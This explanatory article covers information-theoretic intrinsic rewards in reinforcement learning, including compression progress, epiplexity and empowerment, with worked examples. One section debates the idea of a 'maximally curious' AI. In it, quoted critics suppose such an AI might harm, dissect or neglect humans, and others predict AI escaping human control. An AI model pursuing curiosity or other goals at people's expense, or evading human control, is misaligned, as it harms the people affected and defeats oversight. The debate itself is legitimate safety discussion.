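# Information-theoretic intrinsic objectives and what people mean by useful information

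## How information is measured and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a designer writes the reward for a particular task, such as the score in a game or the distance to a target. An intrinsic objective, or intrinsic reward, is a reward that the agent computes from its own experience, without an externally set task. Many intrinsic objectives are amounts of information. They reward the agent for learning, for compressing what it sees into a shorter description, or for having actions that strongly determine what happens next. People also value information, but rarely by its amount, and researchers disagree about how closely these rewards match what people mean by useful information.

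Designers use intrinsic rewards mostly because task rewards can be too rare to learn from. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the standard example. The player scores only by picking up an object, such as a key or a torch, or by reaching the exit, and each of these takes a long run of correct moves. An agent that starts by acting almost at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. A designer can add extra rewards as hints, but this takes expertise and often misfires. It can also require knowing the solution in advance. To reward a robot for every step that brings it closer to its goal through a maze, the designer must already know the shortest path. The common remedy is a weighted sum, $r = \alpha r_{int} + \beta r_{ext}$, which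 gives the agent an intrinsic reward, $r_{int}$, for exploring while it has yet to earn any extrinsic reward, $r_{ext}$, for the task. Sometimes there is no task yet, and the designer hopes the agent will pick up knowledge and skills that make later tasks easier.

### Four quantities

The measures behind these rewards come from telephone and telegraph engineering. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain one is about an outcome when one knows the probabilities and nothing else. He asked three things of it. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes it should grow with their number. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three conditions:

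$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable, measured here in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among 16 equally likely messages has 4, and a certain outcome has none. Shannon proved that this measure follows from a few assumptions, but he wrote that the real justification for the definition would lie in its consequences.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

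$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Here $H(X|Y)$ is the entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Y. Shannon motivated the subtraction with a noisy line. Suppose the line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting that uncertainty gives a rate of 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because it ignores the receiver's uncertainty about where the errors are. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a line whose output is independent of its input, because half the digits would still be right by chance. The correct rate for that line is zero, since the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about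 X by as much as knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of inputs can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Because capacity is a maximum over all input distributions, it depends on the channel and not on what is sent over it. Suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any transmission rate below capacity, but not at rates above it.

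Information gain comes from statistics. It measures how far an observation $y$ changes beliefs about an unknown $\theta$, as the divergence between the beliefs after and before:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(\theta|y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = \sum_\theta p(\theta|y)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta|y)}{p(\theta)}$$

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that experimenters pick the experiment with the largest expected information gain (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). This expected gain is the average over all possible observations, and it equals the mutual information between the unknown and the observation. The criterion is now widely used (*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2026).

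Some accounts, including *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), define the gain as the fall in entropy from the old beliefs to the new ones. This has the same average as the divergence, but the two can differ for a single observation. If someone puts the chance of a fire at 1%, then smells smoke and revises it to 50%, the entropy of their beliefs rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, so the fall-in-entropy definition gives the smell a negative gain. The divergence is 2.3 bits, which seems a much better measure of what the person learned. From here on, "information gain" means the divergence.

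### What Shannon left out

The four formulas don't depend on what the variables stand for. A correlation between fires and alarms counts the same as an equally strong correlation between two meaningless flickers. Shannon left meaning out on purpose. He granted that messages often have meaning, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", because engineers have to build a system that can carry any message before they know which one its users will choose. The formulas therefore measure statistical (or syntactic) information, which is correlation between variables, regardless of what it means or whether it matters. Semantic information is information that is about something or matters to someone, and there are several rival accounts of it.

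The mathematician Warren Weaver gave the omission its best-known form. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, distinguished three levels of problem:

- technical: how accurately the symbols get across;
- semantic: how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning;
- effectiveness: how well the received meaning changes conduct in the desired way.

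Shannon's mathematics applies directly only to the technical level. Weaver's example is a line that can carry only two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, one bit is enough to identify which one the sender chose.

Weaver used the term "useful information" in a narrow sense. Noise makes a received signal more varied, which raises its entropy. Subtracting the uncertainty added by the noise leaves the useful part, which is the mutual information between the message and the received signal. This works well for a telephone line, where everyone agrees on who is speaking and what counts as interference. There is no such agreement for an agent observing the world, so someone must first decide which variable to treat as the message.

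Weaver was more hopeful than his warnings suggest. Any limit at the technical level also applies to the levels of meaning and influence, since a message can convey meaning or influence someone only through the symbols that arrive. He thought the mathematics had prepared the way for a real theory of meaning, though he did not supply one.

### Curiosity, empowerment and skills

Like Shannon's theory, intrinsic rewards in machine learning exclude meaning. This exclusion is part of the definition that Aubret and colleagues adopt, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli "independently of their semantics". The agent must start with no knowledge of what its observations mean. Designers exclude meaning because they want a reward that will work in any environment, much as Shannon wanted a theory that would work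 for any message.

Curiosity rewards are based on what the agent learns or fails to predict. The simplest is prediction error, the distance between the model's prediction of the next observation and the actual observation. Others use information gain, or compression progress, the number of bits by which the agent's description of its experience shrinks as it learns. These rewards can differ because a prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The agent may not yet know how the world works, which more experience would fix, or the outcome may be random, in which case more experience would not help.

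Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of what an agent can do. They treated the agent's interaction with its surroundings as a communication channel, in which an action is the signal sent and a later observation is the signal received (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets it as a measure of both variety and control. An agent has no empowerment if its actions all lead to the same place, or if the outcome is random and its actions don't affect it.

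Skill-discovery methods reward mutual information between skills and states. In Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), for example, the agent draws a random label at the start of each episode and uses it in choosing actions, while a second network predicts the label from the states the agent visits. The agent earns more reward when the predictions are better, so it learns to behave in recognisably different ways under different labels. The reward does not depend on whether any of these behaviours is useful.

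### A display, a code and an alarm

Three simple devices show how far apart the quantities can be. Imagine an observer who can look at each of them once a day.

If a display shows 8 fresh random bits at every look, with all 256 patterns equally likely, then every look has 8 bits of entropy. But an observer who already knows that the bits are random learns nothing from one pattern that helps predict the next.

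A plate on a door shows an 8-bit code that never changes. An observer who doesn't know the code gains 8 bits of information from the first look, because it narrows 256 possible codes to one, and gains none from later looks.

A perfect fire alarm sounds when there is a fire and at no other time, and on any given day the probability of fire is 0.01. The mutual information between alarm and fire is the whole entropy of the fire:

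$$-(0.01\log_2 0.01 + 0.99\log_2 0.99) \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

The calculation is the same one that gave the receiver's remaining uncertainty on the noisy line. At this rate, the observer needs about a hundred days of the alarm to collect as many bits as one glance at the random display provides, yet the alarm may be the only one of the three that a life depends on. Even on a day when the alarm rings, the information gain is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, which is still less than the display provides every time.

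How much information gain an agent earns from the display depends on which beliefs the reward measures. If they are beliefs about the pattern now showing, each look yields 8 bits. If they are beliefs about something lasting, such as the parameters of the agent's model, each look yields nothing once the agent knows that the patterns are random. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a fair die, where an agent rewarded for information gain about the die's state earns $\log 6$, about 2.6 bits, on every throw. Two designers can therefore both say that they reward information gain and build agents that treat the display in opposite ways. Empowerment does not distinguish the three devices, because an agent that can only watch them has no influence over any of them, and so has zero empowerment with respect to each.

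### Three senses of "useful"

Someone who calls information useful may mean that it is true and about something. The alarm qualifies because its ring is about a fire. The random pattern is about nothing beyond the display, and the code is about something only if it fits a lock.

Or the person may mean that the information is learnable, so that the observer gains knowledge that still holds at the next look. The code is the most useful of the three in this sense. The display provides no such knowledge, and the alarm provides very little to anyone who already understands alarms, because its silence today is no evidence about tomorrow. Lindley's criterion fits this sense, at least when the unknown is a lasting one. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* presents it as a measure for experimenters who only want to learn more about a phenomenon.

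Or the person may mean that the information helps someone act. The alarm is useful in this sense because people in the building will act differently when it rings and be better off for it, and the code is useful to someone who has to get through the door. The same alarm in an empty building due for demolition would carry the same 0.08 bits but help nobody.

Weaver's levels include two of these senses, being about something (the semantic problem) and helping someone act (the effectiveness problem). Learnability has no level, probably because Shannon assumed from the start that the probabilities are known. A receiver who knows the statistics of a source can be unsure of the next message but has nothing lasting to learn about the source. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know the probabilities, and learning them is a large part of what its designers want it to do.

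## The view that learnable structure is what makes information worth having

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on curious agents since 1990, considers information worth having if it contains a regularity that the agent does not yet know but can learn. His 2010 paper, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives two examples of data that do not meet this condition. An agent that stays in a dark room can soon predict everything it will see. An agent in front of a screen of white noise never gets better at predicting it. Entropy is near zero in the dark room and near its maximum at the screen, but the agent has nothing more to learn from either.

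In an imagined world of red and blue boxes, every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a source of white noise. An agent rewarded for learning needs only the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains much of what people do for its own sake, including science, music and jokes. A song interests a listener who does not yet know its harmonic pattern but can learn it, and it becomes dull once the pattern is familiar.

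The value of data therefore depends on the observer and changes as the observer learns. By contrast, Douglas Lenat's discovery program EURISKO used a fixed, preprogrammed measure of interestingness, which became less and less appropriate as the program made new concepts out of old ones.

### From rarity to compression progress

Schmidhuber and others reached this position by fixing flaws in a series of earlier rewards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, start with a reward for rarity, where an agent counts how often it has met each situation and prefers those with low counts. This works in a small world until the agent has visited everything about equally often, at which point learning stalls. In a large world almost every camera image is new, so the designer must decide which images are similar enough to share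 a count. The reward then depends on that decision, which is already a model of the world.

Prediction-error objectives explicitly use a predictive model. In Schmidhuber's 1990 system, one neural network predicted the agent's inputs, and another chose actions and was rewarded in proportion to the first network's errors. The design relied on the predictor improving when the agent went where the errors were large. This fails when the errors come from noise or from patterns the predictor can't learn, which causes the noisy-TV problem.

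The 1991 fix was to reward improvement in prediction, now usually called learning progress. In one version, another network learned to predict how much the predictor would change after each observation. White noise pushes the predictor in opposing directions, so the changes cancel out over time and the reward disappears.

These systems measured improvement by average squared error, which is a crude measure when events are partly random. A predictor can learn that a coin is biased and still be wrong about many of the flips. In 1995 Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore switched to information gain, applied to the predictor's probabilities for the next event.

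Information gain is also limited to what the agent's hypotheses can express. An agent that can only predict each digit of π from statistics of the last few would treat the digits as noise, even though a very short program computes them all. To address this, Schmidhuber measured learning by the length of the shortest description the agent can find, since a description can use any kind of regularity a computer can.

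### The two-part code

The usual way to measure that length is a two-part code:

$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D|M), \qquad L(D|M) = -\log_2 P(D|M)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model $M$, and $L(D|M)$ is the number needed to record the data for someone who already has the model. A model that stores the whole history reproduces it perfectly, so $L(D|M)$ is zero, but $L(M)$ is as long as the history. The total is shorter than the history only if the model captures a regularity in the data.

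Compression progress is the fall in this total when the agent replaces an old model with a new one:

$$r_{int} = L_{old}(D) - L_{new}(D)$$

In this sense, an object is interesting to the extent that it reduces the total. The agent must test both models on the same history, because growth in the history would otherwise distort the comparison.

Suppose an agent has recorded the display, the door code and the fire alarm for 1,000 days without noticing any pattern. The record of the random display takes up 8,000 bits, and no model can shorten it, so the agent gains nothing from it. The record of the door code also takes up 8,000 bits, but the agent can replace it with 8 bits for the code and a few more for the rule that it never changes. For the alarm, suppose the agent knows that fires and rings each happen on 1% of days but has not connected them. Its record of the rings then takes up about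 81 bits. Once it sees that the alarm rings exactly when there is a fire, it saves those 81 bits minus the number needed to state the rule.

So compression progress assigns the display the right value, where entropy was badly wrong. It also assigns value to the discovery about the alarm, but about a hundredth of what it assigns to the discovery about the door plate, only because the plate filled more of the record. The formula does not account for how much someone would lose by not knowing what the alarm means.

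Re-testing models on an agent's whole history takes more computation as the history grows, so the systems Schmidhuber had built by 2010 checked only parts of it. In several experiments, curiosity rewards helped agents collect task rewards faster, but Schmidhuber concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes agents do worse.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

An agent knows its compression progress only after it has learned, so it needs a forecast to choose what to study next. Schmidhuber and Herrmann (2026), in *Position*, a presentation for the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". The underlying paper examines whether past progress can predict future progress.

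Herrmann and Schmidhuber use time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, $K^r(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$ within $r$ steps. With a very small step budget, the only option is a program that contains the string and prints it. Larger budgets allow shorter programs that take longer to run. As the budget grows, $K^r(x)$ stays flat between drops, and each drop is a breakthrough. Its lowest value is the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, which has no time limit.

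The agent judges a new object by attaching it to the compressed record of its experience and examining the staircase for the two together. The object may be random noise, which adds nothing. It may have regularities of its own, which give some local progress. Or it may share structure with the old record, so that a single observation shortens the description of many earlier ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this last case the most interesting.

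Their main result concerns stagnation, the gap since the last drop. They prove it for a matching staircase in which the budget is the size of the model in the two-part code:

$$p(\text{further drop}) = 2^{-(t-\hat{m}) + O(\log \hat{n})}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the model size at the last drop, $t$ is the largest size examined so far, and $\hat{n}$ is the length of the string. Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of another breakthrough, and expected progress shrinks at the same rate. After 20 bits without progress, the chance is about one in a million, apart from a correction that can be large for long strings. The best choice is whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. The size of that breakthrough hardly matters in the theory, although several practical methods rely mainly on it.

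The forecast also depends on what kind of world the agent is in. If strings come from typing random bits, a further drop is likely to save only about two bits. If they come from typing random programs, it should save about half of the description length still above the cutoff. Under a third assumption, which penalises slow programs, the chance of a further drop is practically zero.

Translating model size into running time brings in the Busy Beaver function, the longest that any halting program of a given length can run. It grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation:

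| System | What it is | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | rules for rewriting a string of letters | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | a row of on/off cells that update together | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | a programming language with very few instructions | about 2.3 billion |

They ran every program up to a set length, stopping any that passed 100,000 steps, and looked at outputs that several programs produced at different speeds. In all three systems, the longer the wait since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. This is good evidence that the pattern holds outside the theorem's impossible running times. But these were outputs of tiny programs, very different from the images or conversations an agent in the world would have to choose among.

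Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves doubt that recent progress is all that matters in richer domains. Biology and weather seem to offer an almost endless supply of regularities, with each discovery exposing new puzzles, so a long record of progress should count for more there.

They also answer the objection that scientists judge whether a problem is promising by what it is about, which the shape of a progress curve leaves out. They reply that knowledge of content works like a better prior. An agent that recognises a mathematical proof, for example, can expect steady progress from it. They don't want to rely on language models to judge what is interesting, because what a person would learn from may differ from what a machine would. The reply works for predicting what is learnable but doesn't help with importance, since even a perfect prior of this kind would only let the agent predict how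 much shorter its descriptions will get.

### Epiplexity

What counts as learnable structure also depends on how much computing the learner can afford. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a measure around that limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that gives the shortest two-part code:

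$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

The length of that program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract. The other term, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell from true randomness. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues proved that for learners restricted to polynomial-time algorithms, such output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. An encrypted stream therefore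 correctly counts as noise for a learner without the key.

The opposite problem arises with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's definition the trained network contains almost no new information, even though it contains a great deal for a learner that can't redo the whole computation.

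Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. As a network trains, its loss falls, so it needs fewer bits to encode each new piece of data. They add up how far the loss is above its final value at every step. This sum, the area under the loss curve, is a rough estimate of how much the network has learned. Random data give no area because the loss never falls, and trivial data give little because it falls at once. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. A more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long, trains a "student" network on data from a "teacher" network and counts the bits the student needs from the teacher. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

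Compression progress measures how much shorter the description gets, while epiplexity measures how much the learner had to take in to shorten it, so the two can differ sharply. With the door plate, the loss would fall from 8 bits to zero after one look, so the area under the loss curve would be 8 bits. The discovery saved almost 8,000 bits of storage but involves very little structure.

Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on cellular automata, rows of on/off cells in which each cell updates according to its own state and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates, under three rules of almost identical length. Rule 15 makes repeating patterns, which the models learned quickly, so it had low entropy and low epiplexity. Rule 30 stayed unpredictable, with high entropy and no appreciable epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the models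 used more computing power, and epiplexity was high. In a further experiment on rule 54, epiplexity rose with computing power and then dropped abruptly, which shows that the same data can be simpler for a stronger learner. The drop probably happened because the models had enough computing power to apply the short rule repeatedly.

Finzi and colleagues also asked whether models that absorb more structure do better at tasks outside their training. They trained models on the same chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the position-first format produced higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two kinds of model did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the position-first format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

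Text had more epiplexity than chess games, and images had the least, because over 99% of the information in images was random detail such as exact pixel values. This fits the common finding that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. Finzi and colleagues also re-examined a data-selection method that favours the sources on which the loss is falling fastest. Earlier work led by Yiding Jiang, one of those colleagues, had shown that the method improved results on later tasks, and they found that it also raised epiplexity.

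Most of this evidence explains results that people already knew. The chess experiment is closer to a real prediction, but it compared only two formats and found an advantage on one of two tasks. Finzi and colleagues write that epiplexity is "agnostic to whether these structures are relevant to a specific downstream task", so a network can absorb megabytes of information about chess openings without getting better at recognising a fire.

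### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will prefer a universe with interesting things in it. Humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars, so the AI will want humanity to continue. Musk thought this was better than programming in a morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good might flip into the opposite.

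Schmidhuber has made a similar claim, which The Hindu used as the headline of an interview, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. Musk gave no formula for "interesting", but compression progress is one of the best-developed candidates, and it makes the argument easier to check.

Alexander's main objection is that an AI's curiosity about humans wouldn't protect them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest because that was a more efficient way to learn. And once it had nothing left to learn about happy people, it would study something else.

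Compression progress makes that last worry more serious, because the reward for any pattern falls to zero once the agent has learned it. Schmidhuber accepts this consequence. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode that AIs would at first be fascinated by life but would lose interest once they understood it. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that superintelligent AIs would be mostly interested in one another. He did not expect this to be fatal to people, since we have little interest in ants and there are still plenty of them. But this means hoping that AIs would leave people alone, and abandoning the idea that their curiosity would protect anyone.

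A defender of Musk could reply that humanity, like biology or the weather, may never stop producing new patterns. That would keep the AI's attention on people, but it would not give the AI a reason to treat them well.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, which many different goals could produce. An AI that had learned to value complexity might eventually prefer random noise to people. Compression progress would rule out plain noise if a developer could reliably install it as the goal, but Alexander thinks nobody knows how to do that. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

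Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, since happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. They also argue that xAI has already failed to control what its AI values. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). Its instructions had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The episode shows that instructions can have effects their writers did not intend. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because Grok was following a written prompt and no one has described it as having a curiosity reward.

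Musk still held the view in early 2026, though in a weaker form. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he repeated that Earth is more interesting than a bunch of rocks and tied this to xAI's mission of understanding the universe. He also said that "these things are only probabilities" and that humans would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent. Patel asked why an AI would not prefer whatever it could turn humanity into. Musk answered that wiping people out would gain only a few more identical robots and lose all the information associated with humanity. Patel replied that the AI might keep humans on Earth while making a million varieties of robots.

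In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

Musk's later public remarks on safety have relied on other ideas. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading AI companies meet every few weeks to discuss safety and review one another's most advanced models before release, according to Fortune (2026). The following month he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if losing control is inevitable, it is hard to see why it matters who builds the AI first. Musk could have answered, if he believed it, that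 only his company would build an AI whose curiosity led it to find people worth keeping, but the reported remarks do not include that argument.

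## The view that information is useful when it gives control

Compression progress scores the door code about a hundred times higher than the fire alarm, although the alarm is the signal to get out. Other researchers start from what an agent can do. They hold that agents benefit from having control over what happens next, which they measure by empowerment. On this view, information is useful if it gives the agent more control.

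In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a reward that designers would not have to rewrite for every robot and task. Organisms do something similar by keeping quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits, but the quantities that matter had to evolve separately for each kind of organism. They noticed a more general pattern, which they summarized as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and a player of the board game Othello should, other things being equal, try to have more moves available. Someone who doesn't yet know what they will want is still better off being able to get many different things.

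Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing their whole lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues think people use how prepared they are as a rough stand-in for future success. Evolution may have favoured such a stand-in because survival and reproduction give feedback too rarely to shape behaviour for every situation, much as the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* changes too rarely to teach an agent the game. They hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. They present this as a motivation for research and say that the work so far does not settle it.

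### The formula

Empowerment over $n$ steps is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next $n$ actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}) = \max_{p(a^n)} \big[\, H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n}|A^n) \,\big]$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later. The calculation starts from a particular state of the world, so empowerment varies from state to state. $H(S_{t+n})$ measures the variety of outcomes, and $H(S_{t+n}|A^n)$ measures their unpredictability, the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. Empowerment is zero if the outcome never varies, or if knowing the actions doesn't help predict it.

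Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. Someone who sits still all day in an unlocked room has as much empowerment as someone in the same chair who is about to get up and leave. An agent that seeks empowerment estimates this value for the states it could move to and heads for those with higher values. The usual calculation assumes that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. Letting it react to what it senses along the way can raise the value but makes the calculation harder.

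### Five moves on a board

For example, an agent on a 5×5 board can move up, down, left or right at each step, or stay put. A move into the edge leaves it where it is, and its sensor shows its position. Nothing is random, so the unpredictability is zero. The variety is greatest when every reachable cell is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells.

| Starting cell | One step | Two steps |
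|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore move from the corner towards the centre, although nobody gave it a reason to prefer one cell to another. On a board without edges, it could reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, or 61 in five.

The two-step case also shows the effect of taking the maximum. There are 25 possible sequences from the centre but only 13 cells to end up in. Five sequences lead back to the centre, while only one leads to the cell two steps straight up. If the agent chose each sequence with equal probability, the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To get 3.70 bits, it has to favour sequences that end in cells few sequences reach.

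Suppose the agent's only choice is whether to press a button that puts a fresh random pattern on an 8-bit screen. If it presses half the time, the variety of outcomes is 4.98 bits. Of these, 4 bits are unpredictability, because the agent doesn't control which pattern appears. That leaves 0.98 bits, just under 1 because a new pattern occasionally matches the old one. With a million-bit screen, the variety is about 500,001 bits and the unpredictability 500,000, so empowerment is still no more than 1 bit. If the screen refreshes whether or not the agent presses the button, empowerment is zero.

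An agent that knows how its world works therefore gains nothing by staying near noise that it can't control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) points out a problem for an agent that is still learning. A place it has barely explored can look like a source of noise, because its model can't yet predict what its actions will do there, so it may avoid a place where it would have had plenty of control. Empowerment doesn't directly reward an agent for learning what its actions do, so Salge and colleagues regard it as a complement to curiosity.

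### How knowledge becomes control

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its present situation. Salge and colleagues compare three cases:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{free} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

The left term is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about its state. The middle term is the average empowerment of an agent that can recognise some broader context $K$, and the right term is the average for one that knows the full state $R$. The differences between the terms measure how much control the agent gains from knowing more.

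Suppose the 8-bit code on the door plate opens a lock that allows one attempt. A visitor who doesn't know the code has about 0.002 bits of empowerment over the door, all from the chance of guessing correctly. A visitor who has read the plate can open the door or leave it shut, and so has 1 bit. The code's 8 bits add about 1 bit of control. Learning the colour of the door would add none. In general, an agent loses no empowerment by ignoring differences between situations in which its actions work the same way.

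Empowerment is a precise version of the idea that information is useful when it helps someone act. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so that its empowerment is zero. An agent that wants to avoid this has a reason to leave when the fire alarm rings. But the formula doesn't depend on what the agent controls, so a switch for a decorative lamp and a switch for the sprinklers each add 1 bit.

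### What empowerment-driven agents do

In one of the original tests, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on a board without edges and mapped five-step empowerment around it. They kept the formula the same and varied only whether the agent could push the box and whether it could see it. Far from the box, the value was 5.93 bits. If the agent couldn't move the box, it was only an obstacle, and the value near it fell to as little as 5.86. If the agent could push the box and see where it was, the value near it rose to as much as 7.79, because the agent could control the box's position as well as its own. If it could push the box but not see it, the value was 5.93 everywhere.

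They also mapped a 10×10 maze. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent could find a central position by looking only a few steps ahead. Salge and colleagues report that later work found the same tendency in other simple worlds, though nobody knows how general it is. The tendency fails when something important is farther away than the agent can look, such as a box six steps away from an agent that looks five steps ahead.

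Looking further ahead can make empowerment less useful. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells of the maze from anywhere, so every cell would have the same empowerment, 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one. Perfect memory can have the same effect. If the sensor recorded every past action, each sequence would produce a different reading, even for an agent walking into a wall. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since all-powerful and all-knowing agents can't see anything worth doing. A designer has to limit the agent's powers for empowerment to be a useful guide.

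Within suitable limits, maximising empowerment can give results that look sensible. Empowerment-driven agents have balanced poles. In another experiment, researchers evolved the layout of an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment, with a small cost for each sensor. The agent was near the source of a marker substance. With the best layout, it could locate the source in two dimensions if it started close by, but could sense only the direction if it started far away. Salge and colleagues later put agents in a three-dimensional world inspired by *Minecraft*, where they could rearrange the blocks. Agents with different bodies left recognisably different structures. When there were hazards, the agents secured their own survival and made the world easier to get around.

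In these small worlds, being able to move freely is most of what anyone could want. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out the state a designer wants unless that state is highly empowered. For example, the agent won't stay in a corner, where its movement is restricted, even if its task has to be done there.

### Estimating it in larger worlds

The number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions and ten steps there are almost ten million. In a world without randomness, the agent only needs to know how many different states it can reach, so it can try a sample of sequences and count. If it tries $m$ of them, the number of states it should expect to find is roughly

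$$|S| - \sum_s \big(1-p(s)\big)^m$$

where $|S|$ is the number of reachable states and $p(s)$ is the chance that a random sequence ends in state $s$. With ten equally likely states, 50 tries should find nearly all of them. If one state takes up 91% of the chances and the other nine have 1% each, 50 tries should find only four or five. Sampling therefore tends to miss states that take an unusual series of actions to reach, and these may be the ones that matter most.

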